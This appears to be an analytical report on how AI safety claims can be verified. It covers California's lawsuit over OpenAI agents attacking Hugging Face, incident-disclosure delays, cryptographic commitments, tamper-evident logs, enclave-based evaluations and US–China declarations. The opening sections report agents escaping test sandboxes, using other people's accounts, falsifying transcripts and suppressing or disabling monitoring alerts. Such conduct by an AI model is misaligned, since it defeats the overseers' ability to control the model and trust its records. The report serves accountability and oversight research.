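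California sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls two kinds of public assurance from OpenAI misleading: that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that its safeguards included robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to stop models from breaking out. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

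OpenAI gave a similar assurance when it announced the attack on 21 July, writing that its tests run in a "highly isolated environment". A heading in its August report calls that environment secure. The agents got out, so the description was wrong in at least one respect, but it wasn't necessarily dishonest, because a company can sincerely believe in a barrier that later fails. The state claims that OpenAI misled people knowingly, so what matters is what the company knew when it gave each assurance. OpenAI's own dates support the state, because anyone at the company who vouched for its test environments in June did so after colleagues had seen an agent on the internet without permission. OpenAI can answer that the people who spoke had not heard about it. Internal messages would show whether they had, and the state can ask a court to order their release.

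The same evidence only partly supports the "constant oversight" claim. Alerts went off on 27 June and 5 July and staff looked into them, so monitoring existed. But the staff who read the first alert let the test continue, and none of the alerts OpenAI describes came during the three days its agents were inside Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the complaint cites a later report by OpenAI that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

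The complaint also gives a number for contained incidents, which outsiders can almost never learn. The state says OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases reported by the company itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To interpret the number, an outsider would need OpenAI's definition of losing control. They would also need the total number of tests, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", so one incident in the count can involve 700 agents or, presumably, a single agent.

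On 28 July OpenAI had written that its review was finding "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's accounts on public services. That doesn't contradict the later figure, because the two statements count different things and the review was still going on. But someone who had read only the July update would have had no reason to expect a list of more than 80.

According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the state's subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. There may have been one in each month, since the complaint refers to "subpoenas"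 in the plural. Both sides have the subpoenas and the replies, so this is probably the easiest allegation for a judge to check.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He didn't dispute the figure of 80 in the published parts of his statement.

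All the allegations are untested. The state makes them "on information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but has not yet proved them. On 22 November Bonta repeated the main accusations in his newsletter, and Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported no ruling or other step by the court.

### How long others waited

Another incident concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's models gained access on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September:

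12 days left in June + 31 in July + 31 in August + 10 in September = 84 days

The government apparently did not notice the access itself. OpenAI probably told it, since Pusateri said in October that the company had notified the affected organisations. The 84 days could mean that OpenAI knew for weeks and said nothing, which would be a failure of notification, or that it found the access in early September while going through old logs, which would be a failure of detection. Only the date of OpenAI's discovery can show which explanation is right.

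Anthropic's case is harder to date. The company announced on 30 July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the earliest breach was in April, the announcement came 91 to 120 days later.

Delays were shorter when an outside tester found the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cyber test on 25 July in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond their limits. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI detected this on 28 July, contained it within roughly an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI published its account the next day, including a second case in which a model exploited a real website during a test run by Irregular.

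| Incident | First event | First notice to another party | Public disclosure | Who first revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI to Hugging Face, 20 July (9 days) | 16 July (5 days) | Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare | 18 June | Australian government, 10 September (84 days) | After the government learned | Apparently OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April | Not public | 30 July (91 to 120 days) | Anthropic |
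| UK AISI test | 25 July at the earliest | AISI to OpenAI, 3 August (9 days) | 4 August (10 days) | AISI |
| Irregular test | Not public | Irregular to OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August (6 days after the notice) | Irregular |

A fair comparison of these delays has to allow for how each case came to light. Hugging Face's own monitoring flagged an attack that was under way, while Anthropic reported on tests that were already up to four months old. A developer that searches its old records honestly will find old incidents, which will lengthen its average delay. Long delays can be a sign of slow detection, but a developer with no old incidents to report may not have looked for any.

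### Promises and duties to report

OpenAI set out a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September, six days after the Australian government learned about Medicare. Pusateri described it to the Associated Press as a way to identify when agents' actions don't match the company's instructions or goals. By that description, it begins with detection. To be useful to outsiders, a framework of this kind needs to define a reportable event, set a deadline, and list who will be told. Outsiders can then test the definition on past cases. A definition that would not have covered the June alert, in which staff saw agents using an unapproved message board, would miss the kind of early sign that mattered most in July.

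The framework is a company's own promise, and OpenAI can revise it. Legal duties are harder to change, and they come with deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency services office | No individual reports. From 2027, a yearly summary without names |
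| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | New state office | No individual reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, in force for signatories | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing as a rule |

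In all three, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, not from when it begins. A developer could therefore report the Medicare access 84 days late by the victim's count and still meet the legal deadline. This design is weak because a developer that monitors badly gets more time than one that monitors well, although a deadline can hardly start before anyone knows there is something to report.

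The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. California's definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has suggested that the Hugging Face attack caused any such harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the agents' falsified transcripts qualify, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small and raised no catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the state's AI safety law may not have required a report of one of the most serious AI incidents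 so far, which perhaps helps explain why California sued under older, more general laws.

The EU code looks like a better fit because its five-day category includes cyberattacks involving the model. On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. The duty may not cover a research model that was never on sale, but GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. OpenAI may well have filed a report, but only the company and the authorities that received it would know.

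## Making internal records checkable later

Much of the evidence about an incident or a safety test is in files that only the developer holds. An auditor or a court may first see one of those files years later, and will need to know that nobody has rewritten it. The developer can make this checkable by publishing a short code computed from the file at the time of the incident or test, without showing anyone the file itself.

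### Committing to a test plan

The code is a hash, like those that ConductAtlas stores with its copies of system cards. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

Suppose Company A is about to run ten safety tests on checkpoint M-0302. It could do the following:

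1. On 1 March it writes a plan that names the checkpoint, the ten tests, the number of questions in each, the scoring rules and the pass marks.
2. It draws a long random number r and computes c = H(plan ‖ r), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two end to end.
3. It publishes c the same day, somewhere that other people archive, and promises to open the plan by 1 October.
4. It runs the tests between 2 and 13 March and publishes a system card in April.
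5. On 1 October it publishes the plan and r. Anyone can join them, run SHA-256 and compare the result with c.

The random number keeps a guessable document secret. If Company A hashed only the sentence "The model refused 188 of 200 requests", an outsider could hash all 201 possible versions and see which one matched. With a random 32-byte number attached, there are far too many possibilities to try. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) names the two properties that a commitment needs. Hiding means that the code reveals nothing about the document, and binding means that the developer can't later produce a different document that matches the same code.

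Say that Company A reports seven tests in its April system card. Readers have no reason to suspect that there were ten. When Company A opens the plan on 1 October, readers learn about the other three, and the company has to explain what happened to them. It also can't lower a pass mark after seeing the score. It could refuse to open the plan, but everyone would then know that it had broken its promise.

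Company A has to keep r and the exact file. If it loses r or saves the plan in a newer format, the codes won't match, and the company will look dishonest even if it did nothing wrong.

The plan also has to be detailed enough to rule out convenient choices later. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for testing AI agents that do research, fixes the model, tools, budget, baseline, statistical analysis, and rules for stopping and choosing which output counts. Every test that starts uses part of an error budget, even if it crashes. For example, a company that accepts a 5% overall chance of a false pass could allow itself five attempts at 1% each. A bad run that it abandoned would still count as one of the five.

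Some researchers already take steps to make their records checkable. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked five evaluation plans with SHA-256 hashes and explains how to recompute them. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the main run started 18 seconds after the researchers committed its rules, and the results file records which version of the rules it used. The paper discloses that the researchers drafted the rules for an earlier run while it was under way, but before reading any of its output. These times come from the researchers' own records, so a sceptical reader would want an independent timestamp.

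### What an opened plan doesn't prove

A matching code shows that Company A had this exact document by 1 March, but not that the document is true. Even if the plan says that six outside experts will grade the answers, Company A may have used two interns instead.

Company A could also have run an eleventh test that it never wrote down, or run all ten in February and then written the plan around the results. This is more tempting with AI models than with human volunteers, because repeating an AI test may take only an afternoon. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes a template in which researchers sign a statement that they haven't started collecting data, but acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee compliance. A company can provide stronger evidence by publishing its plan before the checkpoint exists, although it may still have practised on earlier checkpoints.

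A company can also commit to several plans and open the best. Suppose that a safe model passes any one test 90% of the time and an unsafe model 30% of the time. If Company A commits to one plan that makes one test decisive, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, and an outsider who starts at even odds moves to 75%. Now suppose that Company A secretly writes eight plans, each with a different decisive test, and publishes eight codes in eight places. An unsafe model will pass at least one of the eight tests with probability

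1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94%

if the results are independent. A safe model will almost always pass at least one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.06, and the outsider should move only to about 51%. The opened plan would look the same in both cases.

To prevent this, Company A can announce a single public series of numbered commitments and declare that any commitment outside it doesn't count. Each entry would include the previous entry's code, so that nobody can insert an extra one later. Company A would also agree to open every entry to an auditor, including those it never makes public. An auditor who finds eight plans for the same checkpoint can then report this without revealing their contents.

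Anthropic (2026) runs something close to such a series, but for software flaws. Its Claude models find security flaws in open-source programs, and Anthropic can't publish the details before the programs' maintainers have had time to fix them. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger had 7,349 hash commitments, one for each finding it had reported or planned to report. Each entry shows only a code and a date until Anthropic tells the maintainer. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw after the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn findings stay in the ledger and are marked, so outsiders can count them, but they can't read any that Anthropic withdrew before revealing them.

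The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the codes. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and warns that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code. A saved copy of the page would show that an entry was public by the day the copy was made.

The same method would suit safety tests, which also involve details that a developer can't publish immediately. No frontier developer appears to publish commitments to its safety-test plans, although doing so would take almost no time or money. Reporting standards have started to cover this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, includes a question about whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before anyone built the test.

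### Logs that can only grow

A developer with millions of records to protect, such as every alert from its monitoring system, can use a hash tree to prove something about one record without showing an auditor the whole file. If it instead published one code computed directly from the whole file, it would have to show the auditor the whole file to prove anything about one alert.

With eight records, the developer hashes each one, then hashes the eight codes in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two to get a single code, the root. It publishes only the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, it gives the auditor record 3 and three codes:

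- the code of record 4, which the auditor combines with the code of record 3;
- the code for records 1 and 2, which gives the auditor the code for records 1 to 4;
- the code for records 5 to 8, which gives the auditor the root.

If the result matches the published root, record 3 was in the tree when the developer published that root. The auditor learns nothing about the other seven records, as long as the developer added random numbers to them as before.

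Doubling the number of records adds only one code to the proof. A log of about one million (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 codes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes, the figure given in the manual for Quipu-Log, a logging program.

A similar short proof can show that today's tree contains every entry of yesterday's tree, unchanged and in the same order, so the developer can add to the log but can't quietly delete or edit entries. Engineers call this an append-only log, and web browsers have relied on the idea for years. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity, covers billions of certificates, and it proposes the same kind of log for the actions of AI agents.

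Such a log would have helped the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it. If OpenAI had published a root every hour, the investigators could have confirmed that nobody had altered the earlier messages. They would still have had to look for the agents' falsified records, because the log would also preserve entries that were false when written.

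### Outside dates and witnesses

An ordinary log gives outsiders little protection if the company under suspicion runs it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose built-in integrity checks assume that customers trust Amazon. A developer can reduce the problem by giving outsiders two small jobs.

An outside timestamping service can supply the date of a record. The developer sends the service a code computed from the document, and the service adds the time and signs both without seeing the document itself. Under EU law, timestamps from officially approved providers carry a legal presumption of integrity. For that reason, *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, would use them to seal batches of records.

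A timestamped record, like an archived web page, may be much older than its date. To show that a test happened after a certain date, Company A could use a public random number drawn on 2 March to choose 200 requests from a pool of 20,000. It could not have known in February which requests would be chosen, though it could have practised on the whole pool.

The other job is to stop a developer from showing one version of the log to auditors and another to customers. Each version could be internally consistent, so neither group would notice. Independent witnesses prevent this by checking that each new root extends the last one they saw, then signing it. Under the technical specification *tlog cosignature*, a reader accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Witnesses don't read the entries. As transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains, a witness to a log of device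 software could not tell whether the software was legitimate.

### Hardware that certifies a test

A developer that runs its own tests and writes its own records can reduce the room for error or fraud by running the tests on a chip that signs a record of what it ran. Brundage and colleagues included secure chips in their 2020 list of ways to make claims about AI verifiable.

The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The chip does some of its work in an enclave, a protected area whose memory it encrypts so that even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. As software loads, the chip computes a hash of each layer and signs the hashes. An outsider compares them with the hashes of software they have inspected. The signed result is called a remote attestation, though it is signed by a chip rather than a legally accountable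 person.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) combines this certificate with hashes, a timestamp and an append-only log. An outsider with those records could confirm that a genuine chip loaded the approved model and instructions, that nobody had changed the input or the answer, and that the record was made before the dispute began.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tried this on safety tests. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks inside an Amazon enclave. The enclave would publish each result to a public log with codes for the model and the test. This worked, but the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, an answer of 500 tokens would take about four and a half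 minutes instead of two and a half seconds. At their prices, each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. They also had to compress the model, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test instead of 58.9%. They expected enclaves on GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times.

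A year later Google tried the GPU version on one of its own models, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August. Evaluators don't want to hand over secret test questions, which might end up in training data, and Google doesn't want to hand over its model weights, so both sides sent their secrets into an enclave, which ran the test. AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage now works, tested the model with unreleased questions on weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own test.

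The model in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which fitted on one Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory. The paper cites an Nvidia figure of less than 5% extra computing, and says that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

They also acknowledge that the pilot depends on trusting Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the certificate. Some of Google's code could not be inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. The pilot therefore protects well against questions leaking by accident, but less well against a dishonest developer.

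A certified score is also of little use to customers unless they know they are using the model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues designed their system so that a user's session runs in an enclave too, and each answer comes with a certificate that links it to the tested model. Adopting this design would be a large change for a company serving millions of people.

Of these tests, only Google's used a frontier developer's own model. Anthropic took part in a 2024 trial with the UK's AI Security Institute, but that trial used GPT-2 and a public dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and Google had moved on to Gemini 4 by November. The largest models need many GPUs at once, and Trask and colleagues say supporting this is their next step.

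### Proving a score without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that "the model with this hash commitment scored 94% on this test" while keeping the weights secret. An outsider can check the proof without trusting a chip maker.

Roughly, the developer turns the calculation into a very large set of equations that all hold only if every step was correct. The outsider, or a hash function in the outsider's place, picks random points to check. If the developer had changed any step, the check would almost certainly fail. *VeriLoRA* (2025) separates proofs that a model gave a particular answer, proofs about how it was trained, and proofs of its overall test scores, the kind that safety claims usually need.

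Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, as the published figures show.

| Source | Model | Time to produce the proof | What the outsider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* (2025), citing another system | LLaMA-2-7B | About 2,646 seconds per token | Full proof |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), on a system called zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 KB, checked in 2.4 seconds |
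| The lighter method in the same paper | Compared with the row above | Milliseconds | About 3.4 MB, checked in 0.012 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 0.125 to 13 billion parameters | Added up from timings of separate operations | Proof about a model with published commitments |

*DiFR* cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days of preparation, and judges the method impractical for commercial use. The estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. One proof covering the finished answer should take much less time, but a safety test may involve thousands of answers. The lighter method is fast because it checks only a path through the network, and its proofs reveal some of the model's weights, so it gives up some of the advantages of a zero-knowledge proof.

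Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves each layer of a model separately so that many machines can share the work. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with proofs whose size doesn't grow with the model. But no frontier developer appears to have used a zero-knowledge proof to support a published safety result.

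The proof also covers only the test questions. Luck and colleagues found that a model can do well on test data its developer knew beforehand and badly on new data of the same kind, so the auditor should choose new questions after the developer has committed to the model.

### Matching records to events

These methods protect a record once it exists, but somebody still has to check that it matches what happened. This is easiest for automated tests, because an enclave can produce the record as it runs the test. It is much harder for human work, because hardware cannot certify that a red team spent 200 hours on a model or that a safety committee read a report before approving a release.

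An embedded evaluator could do part of this checking by picking log entries at random, then asking the people named in them or comparing the entries with emails and computing bills. If 10% of entries are false and the evaluator recognises a false one when checking it, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of exposing at least one. The published roots make the sample more useful because the developer can't alter an entry undetected after learning that the evaluator has chosen it.

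Sampling the log won't reveal events that nobody entered. To find those, the evaluator has to start with evidence from outside the log, such as a customer's complaint about a fault on 4 June, and look for the matching entry. If an engineer objected to a release in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, the evaluator can learn of it only from someone who was there.

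## What another government can check

An evaluator working inside a developer can compare its logs with emails and computing bills. A foreign government can seldom place anyone there, so it usually gets a statement such as this invented one: "Our companies test advanced models, have outside experts red-team them, release them in stages and have a process for incidents." These are the same four claims as in the sample declaration, but here a state makes them about companies it doesn't run, and a rival state has to decide how much to believe.

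### Open, closed and military systems

Some developers publish a model's weights, so any state can download the model and test it on its own computers as often as it likes. Nobody in the developer's country has to agree, or even know. If two governments hash their copies and get the same result, they know they are testing the same model, which is hard to establish for a model that runs only on its developer's machines.

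In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published results from tests of this kind on three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. The US government had a motive to make Chinese models look bad, but any other government can run similar tests on the same DeepSeek files and publish its results if they differ. The Chinese government would find it harder to check the 8% figure, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

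Testing an open-weight model reveals little about the developer's process. Another government might find that the model refuses most dangerous requests without learning whether the developer ever tested refusals. Staged release is also less meaningful for these models, because a developer can't take the weights back once people have copied them.

With a closed commercial model, a foreign state can test only what any other customer can. An agreement could let it check more, as Google's enclave pilot did for Singapore's AI safety institute, but Singapore is a friendly government.

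Outsiders can learn about military AI systems from doctrine, procurement notices, exercises and leaks. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary republished from a WeChat account, relays a CNN report that in the spring of 2026 a chatbot used by an American intelligence analyst wrongly indicated that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces had begun a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and stopped them. CNN cited four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. If the account is right, the public learned from journalists, months later, of a near-confrontation between two nuclear powers.

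| Trace | From public sources | By agreement | Likely to stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of an open-weight model | Whatever the released model does, with or without safeguards | The developer's own test records | Earlier checkpoints, training data |
| Tests of a closed commercial model | The system card, and the product's behaviour if the developer sells to that country | Tests of a named checkpoint in an enclave or by a joint team | Weights, detailed results on weapons |
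| Red-teaming and outside reports | Published reports and their redaction statements | Interviews with the testers, and their terms of access | Successful attack methods, redacted findings |
| Audits and legal filings | Safety frameworks, attestations, court papers | The full audit report in confidence, or a second auditor | Trade secrets, most filings to another state's regulators |
| Staged release | Price pages, catalogues, saved copies | Dated lists of early testers | Names of sensitive customers |
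| Training pauses | The announcement | Job logs, with codes published at the time | The purpose of runs that continued |
| Incidents | Disclosures by victims, lawsuits, press reports | Prompt alerts, a joint investigation | Contained incidents that the developer told nobody about |
| Military systems | Doctrine, procurement notices, leaks | Notice of exercises, invitations to observe them | Models, logs, and who made a given decision |

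A state is best placed to check an incident that reaches its own computers, though it may still learn of the incident late, as Australia did with Medicare.

### When a state speaks for companies

Unlike a government reporting on its own weapons under a missile treaty, a government that vouches for AI testing may not know whether the testing happened. American developers file incident reports with California but have no obligations to the federal government under the White House accord, so a federal official who assures Beijing that they test their models could have seen less evidence than a California official. Companies can also be slow to learn what their own systems have done, as OpenAI was with its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

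A government may also lack the power to find out how its own companies test their AI. In the US, the FRONTIER Act would give federal officials regular audit reports, but Congress hasn't passed it. China's government has more power over its developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo security assessments and register their services, and the regulator publishes lists of the registered ones. Foreign readers can learn from these lists that a service went through the process, but not what the tests found. The Chinese government may therefore know more about its companies' testing than the US government knows about its own companies' testing, while showing outsiders less.

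A rival government may also suspect that the declaring state chose a compliant auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors' independence, but these deal mostly with money and careers and wouldn't reassure a government that fears the security services of the auditor's own country. A team with members from both countries, or from a third one, might reassure it.

These doubts also limit what a state can infer from silence. In an invented example, a country's developers have a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year. Its government hears of 70% of incidents and passes on half of those, so 35% lead to an alert. A rival that receives no alert should lower its estimate only from 20% to about 14%. If the government instead heard of 95% of incidents and passed on 95% of those, the rival should lower its estimate to about 2%.

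### What existing arrangements make public

In April 2024 the US and UK governments agreed that their AI safety institutes would work together on testing. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October and published their findings in November. In December they published findings on OpenAI's o1. Both reports compared the model with others and warned about the limits of the tests. Readers therefore had official statements that government staff had tested each model before release. But the testers came from two allied governments, and the companies took part voluntarily. A rival government would have had more reason to trust a tester it had nominated.

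In July 2026, a wider group of governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Best Practice*, which advises evaluators on automated tests. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. *Best Practice* recommends using the same scoring rules and graders for every model, checking automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample, and recording each change to the test procedure.

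China isn't a member, but a Chinese institute could follow the same steps. If the two sides got different scores for the same open-weight model, they could rule out some mundane explanations, such as different graders. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, or how to interpret results. It therefore helps with part of one of the four claims, and it doesn't include any model's results.

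The G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for developers in October 2023, comes closer to regular reporting. Since February 2025 developers have been able to answer a common questionnaire about matters such as how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The shared questions make evasive answers easier to spot, but answering is voluntary. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them, and no government vouches for them.

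### The US–China dialogue

The arrangement between rivals is newer and has produced fewer documents. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in New York in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", which gives a reader nothing to check. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

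Neither side has published the channel's working details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't name who would staff it or explain what would happen after an alert. Huxiu adds that in September the two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat. Until they settle that, neither can show that the other failed to send a promised alert.

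The November exchange was planned for the 27th, but it is unconfirmed that the officials met. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says both sides had confirmed that date, and it counts the September talks, led by Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as the first round. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as due that month. Both pieces predate the 27th, so they are evidence only of a plan. Official accounts from both governments, with matching dates and names, would confirm the meeting. An announcement that the November commitment had been met would not be enough, because Xi also raised AI safety with Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that conversation.

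Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would fit with the exchange of testing practices that Bessent said he expected. Even a short agreed list of requirements would give each side criteria for checking the other's declarations.

The understanding on military AI shows how much can depend on one person's account. According to AsiaOne, Bessent first said on television that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second promise is much narrower. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi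 said that AI must always remain under human control, without mentioning the military. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even with goodwill, because no foreign observer could tell whether an officer weighed a decision for ten minutes or approved it in two seconds.

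### Lessons from biological weapons returns

States have exchanged unverified declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention since 1987. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on a system to verify compliance collapsed in 2001. The declarations are due by 15 April each year and cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons work.

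For most of that time, fewer than half the members filed in a typical year, but the share rose past half in the early 2020s. Some states publish their returns, while others share them only with other members.

Outsiders check the returns against open sources. A scientific paper may name the laboratory where the work was done and its safety level, and a researcher can then look for that laboratory in the country's return. Patents, building contracts, satellite images and outbreak reports can be used the same way. These checks can expose an omission only if another record exists. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange while secretly running a huge weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, and critics pointed out that the United States had left them out of its returns.

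A yearly AI return would have similar weaknesses and some of its own:

- Laboratories stay in one place for decades, but developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a return filed each April would often describe models that customers no longer used.
- The convention bans biological weapons, so an undeclared facility raises the question of a breach. No treaty bans powerful AI models, and a state that left one out might be breaking only a promise to list it.
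- Governments run most biodefence programmes, while AI returns would depend on what private companies told their governments.

Outsiders can't visit a foreign AI laboratory, but they can often use its model, so they could test some of what a state had declared about the model.

### Treaty-grade assurance

Some people call AAL-4, the highest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, "treaty-grade." The group wants audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, so a declaration about one checkpoint would not carry over to its successor. Since AAL-4 isn't feasible yet, the group wants leading companies to start pilots.

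A treaty would probably need more than AAL-4, which is designed to detect deception by a company. A rival government also fears that a company and its government will deceive it together. That government controls inspectors' visas, can order the company to stay silent, and may run laboratories that no company audit covers. The parties would therefore need a way to search for undeclared computing centres, which is one reason counting chips still matters.

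They would also need measuring equipment that both sides trust. Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer. With an Nvidia chip, Chinese officials would have to trust an American company, and American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese chip. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar difficulty. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium with the properties of weapons material, while showing inspectors only a pass or a fail. They built prototypes but never put the system into use, although checking the plutonium was a much simpler task than determining whether a model is dangerous.

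### A declaration that names its evidence

Two governments could improve on the present statements without waiting for AAL-4. In this invented example, Country X rewrites the sample declaration for Country Y so that every clause names a document, a date and someone who can confirm it.

1. **Testing.** Company A tested checkpoint M-0302 between 2 and 13 March, under a plan whose code it published on 1 March. The results are in its system card of 1 April. Dr Baker of our testing institute read the full log and can confirm the dates and scores.
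2. **Red-teaming.** Organisation C attacked the same checkpoint from 16 to 20 March and published its report on 25 March. Its lead tester, Ms Chen, can confirm what her team could and could not reach.
3. **Release.** Company A opened access to 40 security firms on 1 April and to all customers on 1 May, as its posts on those dates show. Mr Evans, who audited the access records, signed a statement on 15 May and can confirm both steps.
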